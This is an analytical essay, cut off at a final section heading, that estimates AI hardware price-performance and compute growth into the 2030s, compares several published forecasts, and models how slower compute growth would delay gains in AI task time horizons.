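Chip prices leave out servers, networking and buildings. *Slowdown After 2028* compares whole training systems and finds that the cost of 10^15 16-bit operations per second fell from about $45,000 with H100s to $22,000 with Blackwell chips two years later. Training budgets offer a rough check on this decline. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year and their compute fivefold, so a dollar has bought about 1.43 times as much compute each year as the year before.

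| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025, fitted trend | 1.49× |
| The same, without adjusting for inflation | 1.45× |
| The same, comparing only the first and last quarters | 1.40× |
| First and last quarters, rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed | 1.3× |
| Whole training systems | 1.42× |
| Training compute per dollar of training cost | 1.43× |

The fourth row matters for labs that train in 8-bit arithmetic. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending on AI chips at the end of 2025. It does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the slightly older GB200, but 8-bit arithmetic no faster. Epoch AI's measure counts the full 4-bit speedup, which some training runs can't use.

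A fair estimate of the present trend is that performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold each year. Older estimates were lower. Rahman (2024), for example, estimated an improvement of around 30% each year.

Peak speed is a poor measure of a chip's useful work because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

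### Where did the gains come from?

Smaller transistors used to provide most of the improvement in computers, but TSMC's figures show that they now contribute much less. Its 2-nanometre process, which entered production in late 2025, fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than its 3-nanometre process of 2023. The next full step, called A14 and planned for 2028, should add another 20%. Together, the two steps would increase density 1.38-fold in five years, or only about 7% a year.

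Energy efficiency improves faster. Each of the two steps cuts the power needed at a given speed by 25–30%, so the same electricity should support 1.8 to 2 times as much computation after five years, a gain of 12–15% a year. This is the more useful figure if data centres keep costing about the same per gigawatt, because compute per dollar then rises as fast as compute per watt.

Smaller transistors don't save much money on the chip itself. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that for the B200, another Blackwell chip, the processor dies make up less than 15% of the production cost. If TSMC charged 50% more for the wafers, the B200 would cost only about 7% more to produce.

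Most of the recent gain in performance per dollar came from chip design. The H100 and the GB300 use the same generation of manufacturing process, yet the GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. Nvidia joined two large dies in one package and gave more of their area to circuits that multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI. Engineers may find more improvements of this kind, but each one gives a one-time gain. Joining four dies instead of two would add little performance per dollar if the package cost twice as much.

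Using shorter numbers is the clearest source of one-time speed gains. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), chips became about ten times as fast when developers moved from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. Without such changes, operations per second have grown much more slowly, by around 20% a year in one Epoch AI analysis and 36% in another that looked only at 16-bit arithmetic.

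Developers have since moved much of their work to 8 bits, and the newest chips support 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and each makes it harder to train a model accurately. If both worked, they might make chips four times as fast, which would add about 15% a year over a decade. Frontier training probably couldn't use all of that speedup.

Memory has limited chip performance. Its capacity and bandwidth grew only 19% a year, doubling every four years, so as chips' arithmetic gets faster, they sit idle more of the time until data arrives. Networking is a smaller cost, at 15–20% of the cost of a cluster. Even if it became free, each dollar would buy at most 1.25 times as much compute, equal to eight months of growth at the present rate.

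### How much would a smaller Nvidia margin help?

AI chips sell for far more than they cost to make. The B200 costs $6,400 to produce, and a gross margin of about 80% implies a price of $32,000. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $12,800, and the same money would buy 2.5 times as many chips. That would equal 2.7 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

But the buyer also pays for the rest of the data centre. Suppose Nvidia's chips make up half of the total cost. The same price cut makes the whole data centre 30% cheaper, so each dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute, which is about one year of growth. If Nvidia gave up its entire margin, each dollar would buy 1.67 times as much, or a year and a half of growth.

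The discussion under *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more generous upper limit on the savings from lower margins. Nesov assumes there that 90% of the price of an H100 server is margin. Removing all of it would cut the cost of a training system from $49,000 to about $18,000 per chip. Even then, compute growing 1.4-fold a year would take about 20 years to increase 2,000-fold, instead of 22.5.

The real gain would probably be smaller. The $6,400 leaves out research and software, which Nvidia also has to pay for, and Nvidia probably earns less on complete systems than on single chips. Google also gets much of this gain already. At the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, its TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, though Google's customers don't get the chips at that price.

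Competition hasn't yet reduced Nvidia's margins. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. If margins fall during the 2030s, that could add 3–5% a year to price-performance for a decade. If they fall before 2030, compute will grow faster this decade and slow more sharply afterwards.

### Has expensive memory broken the trend?

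Memory prices rose so fast in 2026 that they could cancel much of the gain from the next generation of chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the memory used in computers and AI chips, rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

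The price of high-bandwidth memory, which makers sell under longer contracts than other memory, is due to catch up with other memory price increases in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects the average to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

A B200 holds 192 gigabytes, or 1,536 gigabits. At $3.70 each, its memory would cost about $5,700 instead of $2,900, and the whole chip would cost about $9,200 to produce. The effect on buyers depends on what Nvidia does with its price:

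| Nvidia's response | Price of a B200 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the price | $32,000 | 71% |
| Adds only the extra cost | $34,800 | 74% |
| Keeps its margin | $46,000 | 80% |

If Nvidia raised prices only enough to cover its extra cost, buyers would be set back about three months at the present rate of progress, compared with about 13 months if it raised them enough to keep its margin. Nvidia seems to be choosing an increase between the two. It expects its gross margin to drop to 71–72% and then recover to 72–73% in its next financial year as higher prices take effect, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*.

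Newer chips need more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)). At those prices, Rubin's memory alone would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than the total production cost of a B200.

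The effect on whole data centres could be larger still. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that total spending will rise 50% in 2027. That would leave 9% less money than in 2026 for everything else, including processors, networks and buildings. The forecast looks too extreme, since Patel put memory's share at about 30% in 2026, but even a much smaller shift would slow the growth of compute in 2027.

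Chip designers are looking for ways to use less memory. 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, reports that they are considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. The shorter stacks would cost 10–20% more per gigabit, but each would be 20–27% cheaper because it holds a third less. The same number of memory dies could also equip up to 50% more chips. This would nominally raise operations per dollar, but it would take more of these chips to hold a large model.

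The memory shortage is more likely to delay the fall in the price of computation than to end it. Most of the rise in memory prices is extra profit for memory makers, and new factories should start to bring prices down around 2028. TrendForce expects quarterly increases in ordinary DRAM prices to shrink from 5–10% at the start of 2027 to 0–5% by the end of the year. If memory prices then fall sharply, price-performance could improve quickly for a year or two, but much of that gain would only make up for what was lost in 2026 and 2027.

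### What do chipmakers plan for the 2030s?

Chipmakers have plans for better transistors until at least the mid-2030s. In TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the gate that switches each transistor on and off surrounds thin sheets of silicon, which reduces current leakage. The next large change is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which puts one of the two kinds of transistor that every logic circuit needs on top of the other. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with chipmakers, expects CFETs in the early 2030s. It hopes to replace the silicon in the transistor's channel with materials only a few atoms thick later that decade.

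CFETs, which stack two transistors, can at most double the number in a given area, and wiring takes up some of the gain. If they doubled density over five years, density would grow 15% a year, twice the rate TSMC plans for 2023–2028. Adding a third or fourth layer would be harder, because each layer adds manufacturing steps and makes heat harder to remove.

ASML's High-NA machines help the density trend continue, but probably won't speed it up. They use EUV light like the standard machines, but their larger mirrors collect it from a wider angle, so the smallest features can be 1.7 times smaller and, in principle, 2.9 times as many can fit in the same area. In practice, the machines mostly save steps by printing in one exposure some patterns that otherwise take two or three. They also expose only half as large an area at a time, which complicates making AI chips with very large dies. TSMC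 decided it could make A14 chips without them, while Intel planned to use them for its competing 14A process.

The semiconductor industry's shared roadmap, published by the IEEE, has long projected that transistors will stop shrinking sideways around the end of the 2020s and that progress will then come from stacking. Stacking raises performance per chip more easily than performance per dollar, since every layer adds manufacturing steps. For AI, its greatest benefit may be shorter connections between processors and memory. Moving data between them often takes more energy than the calculation, so placing memory directly on top of the processor could save a lot of power if engineers can keep both cool.

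### How close are the physical limits?

Physical limits probably won't stop progress before the late 2030s. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A GB300 uses around 10^−13 joules for each 4-bit operation, roughly 30 million times as much. Real chips can't come close to this minimum, because one operation involves many bits, transistors need strong signals to avoid errors, and most of the energy goes into charging wires.

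In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those then in use. If efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, chips would reach that limit around 2039, and at 1.3-fold a year, around 2043. Progress would probably slow well before then, as the easier improvements ran out.

Such forecasts have a mixed record. Another estimate, from 2023, allowed for at most a hundredfold gain over 15 years, or 1.36-fold a year. Chips have so far improved slightly faster than that. Engineers have repeatedly found ways around limits on one part of a computer by improving another, so some forecasters pay little attention to lists of remaining improvements.

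### Would progress slow if chip sales stopped growing?

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the long-run trend can continue without increasing amounts of research. Those who trust the trend point out that computation has become cheaper for decades, even as the underlying technologies changed. Nesov warns against labelling particular gains as one-time, because much of the historical trend is probably "built out of such factors". A forecaster in 2005 who excluded every one-time gain would have missed most of the later progress.

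Sceptics reply that chipmakers kept up the trend by spending more and more on research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If chip sales level off, research budgets may too, and each further gain would then take longer.

Their finding makes it possible to estimate the effect. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years is 7% a year. Suppose research has to grow at this rate to keep price-performance growing 1.4-fold, and then stops growing. After *t* years, the growth rate would be

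g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + r × t)

where g₀ is the natural logarithm of 1.4 and r is the natural logarithm of the required yearly increase in research, here 1.07. Price-performance would keep improving, but a little more slowly each year. The required increase may be higher today, because companies have been spending much more on AI chips in particular, so the table also shows two higher values.

| Research growth needed for 1.4× a year | Growth after 5 years of flat research | Growth after 10 years | Total gain in 10 years |
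|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 1.29× | 1.22× | 13-fold |
| 20% a year | 1.19× | 1.13× | 7-fold |
| 57% a year | 1.11× | 1.06× | 4-fold |

If research kept growing as required, the total gain in ten years would be 29-fold. The last row uses the past year's increase in Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research. That row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because price-performance grew about as fast when Nvidia was spending much less.

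The strongest reply to the sceptics is that research budgets can keep growing after sales stop growing. Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in its latest quarter, or 8% of revenue. If its revenue and gross margin stayed level, it could raise these expenses 20% a year for 12 years before they used up its gross profit. Shareholders would object long before then, but the expenses could still grow for several more years. However, profit that Nvidia spends on research can't also go towards lower prices, so forecasts shouldn't count the full benefit of both.

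Research also takes years to affect products. TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process into high-volume production, so most of the manufacturing research funded by the present boom will reach customers in the early 2030s. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected unusually fast gains before 2030 for this reason and because of falling margins. If spending levels off in 2030, the effect on manufacturing might not become obvious until about 2036. The effect on chip design would appear sooner, because a new design takes only two or three years.

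This delay is good evidence against a sudden fall in the early 2030s, but weak evidence that the trend will hold until 2040. It also isn't clear how much of the work the extra money can speed up. Nvidia can hire more chip designers, but new transistor types depend on slow experiments at a few research centres and equipment makers.

### Could AI design better chips?

AI already helps to design chips. Google has used its AlphaChip system to lay out parts of several generations of its AI chips. In 2025 its coding agent AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of a future chip. Both improvements are small.

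Better AI could shorten the time it takes to design a chip. If that time fell from two years to one, customers would get each improvement a year earlier, a one-time gain of about 1.4-fold. AI would speed up the trend for longer only if it kept finding better designs faster than human engineers do. AI could also help more companies design their own chips, which would tend to lower Nvidia's margin.

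Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, so engineers wait that long to test a complete new process. AI can help them choose better experiments and simulate some of them, but it can't move wafers through the factory much faster. Memory and packaging make up most of a chip's production cost, and better circuit design does little to reduce those costs.

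If the 7% figure is right, though, AI tools that made chip researchers 7% more productive every year would make up for a complete freeze in research spending. That seems achievable with AI well below the level of AGI.

### What rate is most likely?

The table multiplies the lasting sources of growth by what falling margins could add over ten years. The design and margin figures are rough judgements.

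| Source | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 1.10× | 1.13× | 1.15× |
| Chip and package design, including shorter numbers | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.15× |
| Lower margins | 1.00× | 1.04× | 1.06× |
| Price-performance, per year | 1.16× | 1.29× | 1.40× |
| Total gain in 10 years | 4-fold | 13-fold | 29-fold |

Today's rate would continue only if all three sources did well at once. The slow case would require manufacturing to improve more slowly than TSMC's recent pace and design to contribute far less than it has lately. The middle case also matches the total gain in the research model when spending freezes and the required growth is 7% a year.

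If the amount of compute a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold a year, it would take nearly nine years to increase tenfold, compared with a little under seven at 1.4-fold. In any forecast that assumes 1.4-fold, using the lower rate would reduce the yearly multiple for compute growth by about 7%, for example from 1.5 to 1.4.

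## What rate of compute growth do the forecasts imply for the 2030s?

Most forecasts imply that AI compute will grow about 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year in the 2030s if AGI doesn't arrive first. The best single guess is about 1.5-fold, well above a stall but only about a third of the recent pace, measured in orders of magnitude.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* extends the trend in the largest training systems of the past few years. The speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic, and the costs include buildings and networks.

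| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10^18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, on trend | | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030, on trend | | About 2 × 10^23 | $770 billion |

Computing power rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while costs rise 2.35-fold a year. Nesov thinks somebody might just about pay $140 billion for a system in 2028, but that nobody will pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, systems improve only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Computing power grows 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but at the slower rate it takes until about 2050 to grow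 2,000-fold again.

The trend has held up so far. The system Nesov forecast for 2026 is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million. The 2028 system looks less likely to arrive on time. It would need about 15 million H100-equivalents, and the largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have about a quarter of that in January 2028. Nesov also had doubts about the 2028 date, and wrote in the comments that 5-gigawatt systems might not appear until 2029–2031.

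The spending limit looks too low. Nesov suggested that if AI didn't get much better than it was in 2025, the winning companies' revenue might level off at around $100 billion a year, about what a technology giant earns from something mildly useful to everyone. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is already $68 billion and still growing fast. That makes a spending plateau in 2028 less likely, though it doesn't change what happens to compute growth once spending levels off.

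### How the estimate rose to 1.55

The main objection came from a commenter called romeo, who is evidently Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Dean wrote that scenario's compute forecast and used the same growth factors in the comments. Dean preferred to start from chip supply:

training compute = computing power per unit of chip area × area of AI chips produced × share used in the run × length of the run

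Dean estimated 3.3-fold growth a year until about 2028 by multiplying 1.35 for better chips, 1.65 for higher production and 1.5 for a rising share. This is close to Nesov's 3.55. After that, Dean assumes the share stops rising, production growth falls to about 1.3-fold a year and chip improvement falls to 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year.

Dean argued that a forecast of 1.4-fold annual compute growth was too pessimistic. Even if production grew only 1.2-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.4-fold with chips improving just 1.16-fold a year, and Dean expected chips to improve faster than that.

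Nesov then revised his spending estimate based on the dot-com boom. The largest investment projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending follows the same pattern, the richest companies of 2050 could invest three times $140 billion, or $420 billion a year. A training system that used two years of that budget would cost $840 billion.

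That is six times the cost of the 2028 system, so cost grows a little under 1.1-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for cheaper hardware gives compute growth of about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold gain arrives around 2045 instead of 2050. Dean and Nesov agreed that this rate was roughly plausible for 2028–2045.

The dot-com comparison may understate future spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet was already spending capital at an annual rate of about $206 billion, half of what Nesov assumed the richest companies could spend in 2050.

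But the assumptions behind the two calculations that give 1.55 don't fit together well. If hardware per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and computing power per unit of chip area improves only 1.2-fold, each dollar has to buy 17% more chip area every year. By 2045 it would buy about 14 times as much as in 2028. Nesov expected the cost of chip area not to fall, because wafers are getting harder to make. If that cost stayed constant, 1.1-fold annual growth in spending and 1.2-fold annual improvement in chips would increase compute only 1.32-fold a year.

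A later comment by Dean closes most of this gap. Dean now expected computing power per unit of area to rise 1.25-fold a year and the area that a dollar buys to rise 1.1-fold, so computing power per dollar would rise almost 1.4-fold. Combined with Nesov's spending growth, that gives total compute growth of 1.51-fold a year.

Part of the 1.1 comes from an expected fourfold gain in compute per dollar as Nvidia's profit margin shrinks. Nesov replied that the margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing all of it would increase compute per dollar by at most a third. If that smaller gain is spread over 20 years, hardware per dollar improves 1.33-fold a year and compute grows 1.46-fold. The agreed rate is therefore probably a little high if spending grows as slowly as Nesov assumed.

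Nesov expected a crash and recovery along the way, so 1.55 is an average of uneven growth rates. Four years of 1.3-fold annual growth followed by 13 years at 1.64-fold would give the same total by 2045. The timing of the growth matters a great deal for forecasts of AGI by 2035.

The whole exchange is about a world in which AI makes no transformative advance before 2045, a scenario Nesov didn't particularly expect. Nesov also assumed that training models to reason with reinforcement learning would fail to scale. Part of that assumption already looks wrong, since reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and has brought large gains in mathematics and coding.

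### Why do forecasts in gigawatts show slower growth?

*Compute Forecast — Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026) projects that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth has slowed from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold today, and the paper projects a further fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chipmakers won't have enough EUV machines.

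Most of that slowdown happens before 2030. The forecast puts capacity at 300 gigawatts in 2030, a figure that an earlier version attributes to the AI Futures Project. If capacity grew 2.2-fold in 2026, to 66 gigawatts, it would then have to grow about 1.46-fold a year on average from 2027 to 2030 to reach 300. Growth clearly tapers, but the taper starts earlier than the scaling-window argument assumes.

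Growth in gigawatts doesn't include improvements in energy efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, 1.25-fold annual growth in gigawatts means 1.75-fold annual growth in compute, or 1.5-fold if efficiency improves by 20%.

The right way to convert growth in gigawatts into growth in computing capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year in the past, about the same as the 3.4-fold historical growth in gigawatts. Either the two figures cover different periods or the average chip in use hardly became more efficient.

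Dean's 2025 forecast for AI 2027 also shows how much the unit matters. It projected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that chipmakers had sold, but only 15 gigawatts of power, about half the actual figure.

Growth after 2031 also depends on the curve used to extend the forecast. Juijn and colleagues extended the AI Futures Project's path by a year with a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. A logistic curve through 30, 300 and 373 gigawatts levels off at about 520, so capacity would grow 15% in 2032 and 9% in 2033. Nothing suggests that 520 gigawatts is a real limit, and Juijn and colleagues used the curve for only one year. Extending it further would bring growth in gigawatts close to a stall, but with a 40% annual gain in efficiency, compute would still grow about 1.5-fold in 2033.

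Even 370 gigawatts may be optimistic. Juijn and colleagues calculate that the world's EUV machines could produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, and treat half of that as a conservative upper bound. Their forecast requires AI to use an average of around 40% of the machines' capacity over those years. Enverus expects AI's share to be only about 30% in 2030.

Forecasters have revised their estimates in opposite directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected 435 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, which would have required 1.9-fold growth a year after 2027. The later figure of 300 gigawatts is about 30% lower.

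Energy analysts started with much lower forecasts but have been raising them. The research firm BNEF now expects US data centres of all kinds to need 194 gigawatts in 2035, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). That is 83% more than it forecast seven months earlier and about 2.5 times its forecast of April 2025. Juijn and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI capacity at a little under 70%, or about 255 gigawatts in 2031. The two forecasts are still several years apart, even allowing for differences in how they count gigawatts.

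The AI Futures Project has since published another scenario, *AI 2040*, with its own compute supplement. In the scenario, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, countries use tradable limits on compute to cap its growth at one doubling a year.

A cap at that level would be pointless if growth had already slowed to 1.5-fold. But AI in the scenario is powerful enough to make the economy grow about 85% a year by 2032–33, so the scenario's compute growth rates don't apply to a world that doesn't yet have AGI.

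### The forecasts side by side

The last column converts each forecast to growth in compute. The table includes Kwa's forecasting model for METR because its assumptions cover the whole decade.

| Forecast | What grows | Original unit | Annual growth in that unit | Annual growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowdown After 2028*, article | Largest training system after 2028 | Operations per second | 1.4× | 1.4× |
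| *Slowdown After 2028*, discussion | Training system or world supply, 2028–2045 | Operations per second | 1.55× | 1.55× |
| 80,000 Hours | Total compute once chip supply is the limit | Operations | About 1.5× | About 1.5× |
| AI 2027 | Chip production after 2027 | Chip area | 1.25× | 1.7×, if chips improve 1.35× |
| Juijn and colleagues | Installed AI capacity in 2031 | Gigawatts | 1.25× | 1.5–1.75× |
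| Kwa | Compute in the model | Operations | 2× in 2030, 1.7× in 2040 | Same |

Kwa's assumption implies the fastest growth, about 550-fold over the 2030s, compared with 80-fold at 1.55x a year and 29-fold at 1.4x. A timelines model that uses it will show a milder slowdown than one that uses the other forecasts.

The other forecasts are similar partly because they share people and data. Dean worked on two of them, Juijn and colleagues drew on work by Dean's organisation, and nearly everyone took the rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI. Todd and Dean get the same total from different estimates, since Todd multiplies 1.2 for production by 1.3 for better chips, while Dean uses 1.3 for production and 1.2 for better chips.

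Todd's split is easier to defend, because 30% production growth would require ASML to expand much faster, unless AI kept taking capacity from other products.

### Why the stock tapers even if production growth drops suddenly

Growth in the compute stock slows gradually after a sudden change in production, just as it does when spending levels off. If chip sales had always grown at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips would make up 60% of the stock.

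Suppose the stock is 100 units, 60 of which the industry produced in the past year. Production growth then drops from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold a year. The industry makes 72 units in the next year, bringing the stock to 172, and 86 in the year after, bringing it to 258. Although production growth fell in a single step, the stock's annual growth falls gradually, from 2.5-fold to 1.7, then 1.5, then 1.4.

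The table adds one case in which production stops growing and another in which it grows at Dean's rate of 1.56. All figures are in units of compute, so better chips count as higher production.

| Years after the change | Stock growth if production grows 1.2× | If production stays flat | If production grows 1.56× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72× | 1.60× | 1.94× |
| 2 | 1.50× | 1.38× | 1.75× |
| 3 | 1.40× | 1.27× | 1.67× |
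| 4 | 1.34× | 1.21× | 1.63× |
| 5 | 1.31× | 1.18× | 1.60× |
| Eventually | 1.2× | 1× | 1.56× |

These figures ignore retirements. If companies scrapped every chip after five years, the stock would stop growing after four years of flat production. With production growing 1.2-fold a year, retirements would make little difference at first, because chips made five years ago are such a small share of today's stock.

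In the right-hand column, the extra growth in the first few years makes the stock about 1.67 times as large as it would have been if growth had dropped straight to 1.56-fold a year. That is a small difference, equal to a little more than one extra year of growth at that rate.

Growth in the largest training systems could slow sooner than growth in total compute. Labs usually build these systems from the newest chips, so their size depends more on current production and budgets than on the total stock of chips. If spending levelled off in 2029, the growth of new training systems could fall almost immediately to the rate of hardware improvement, while the world's compute was still growing 1.6-fold a year. A lab could soften the drop for a while by linking older sites or moving chips from other work.

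### How long would another 2,000-fold gain take?

Small differences in the annual growth rate lead to large differences in compute over a decade or two. The dates below assume that the fast growth ends in 2028, as in Nesov's original calculation.

| Annual growth in compute | Years for a tenfold gain | Years for a 2,000-fold gain | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 8.8 | 29 | 2057 |
| 1.4× | 6.8 | 23 | About 2050 |
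| 1.55× | 5.3 | 17 | 2045 |
| 1.75× | 4.1 | 14 | 2042 |
| 2× | 3.3 | 11 | 2039 |
| 2.5× | 2.5 | 8 | 2036 |
| 3.55× | 1.8 | 6 | 2034 |

The top row uses Nesov's original method with the more likely 1.3-fold annual rate of hardware improvement. If spending stopped growing, the second 2,000-fold gain would take until the late 2050s. If spending grew with the economy at 3% a year, compute would still grow only about 1.34-fold a year.

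Compute growth above 1.75-fold a year would probably need more electricity than suppliers can add in the early 2030s. Doubling compute every year would also require AI chip production to rise about 50% a year, if chips improved 1.3-fold a year. Chipmakers could sustain that for a year or two by shifting capacity from other products, but not for a decade.

Compute growth of about 1.5x a year fits the early 2030s best, with new factories adding roughly 20% a year to production and better chips adding 25–30%. Growth could be somewhat higher just after 2030, while the stock of compute is still adjusting, and would fall towards 1.35x a year once AI spending can grow no faster than the economy.

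The date when fast growth ends also matters. If training systems kept growing 3.55-fold a year until 2030 instead of 2028, they would be about five times as powerful in 2030 as on a path that slowed to 1.55-fold in 2028. The slower path would take almost four more years to reach that level. Two more years of 3.55-fold growth are unlikely because Epoch AI expects longer lead times for large projects, but even a partial extension would mean much more compute at the start of the 2030s.

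## How much does slower compute growth slow AI progress?

If AI compute grows about 1.5-fold a year in the 2030s, AI progress will probably slow to 30–80% of its 2019–2025 pace. The low figure assumes that labs stop adding researchers, and the high figure assumes that AI does all the research. If AI research yields more progress than the cautious estimates suggest, progress could speed up instead.

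Whitfill and colleagues built the clearest model of how compute growth affects AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 80% horizon is shorter. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or roughly 3.3-fold growth a year.

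### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute that labs use for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. The derivation goes as follows, with growth rates in logarithms, so that twice the rate means twice as many orders of magnitude a year:

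1. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.
2. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Growth in A is then (λ/β) × growth in E.
3. Growth in Y is γ × (growth in C + growth in A), where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute.
4. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Growth in Y is therefore γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute.
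5. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant.

If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, a tenfold increase in R&D compute eventually makes the time horizon 7.7 times as long. About half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from better algorithms.

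In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that pattern held and compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 20 months instead of every seven.

The data can't show that compute caused the progress. OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially in those years, so a model with staff as the only input might have fit the data about as well. The proportionality comes mostly from the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve.

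### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues could test one part of the model, the claim that γ is constant. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

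A single slope explained most of the variation across 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

This is decent evidence over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. It also doesn't test the second equation, because the algorithms within each family didn't change.

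### How late would the milestones be?

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In their forecast, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. This delays AI completing one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and with 80% reliability by seven years.

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more because they are further away when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 20, each remaining doubling takes 13 months longer. A milestone two doublings away then arrives about two years late, and one six doublings away arrives six and a half years late.

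The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the projected delay before AI can complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Progress since then has made some of these dates look too late. By September 2026, models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, according to 80,000 Hours, and the time horizon was doubling every four months. At that pace they would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) in August 2028, probably before compute growth has slowed much. At the old seven-month pace, they would get there in early 2030.

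### Progress sped up, but compute growth didn't

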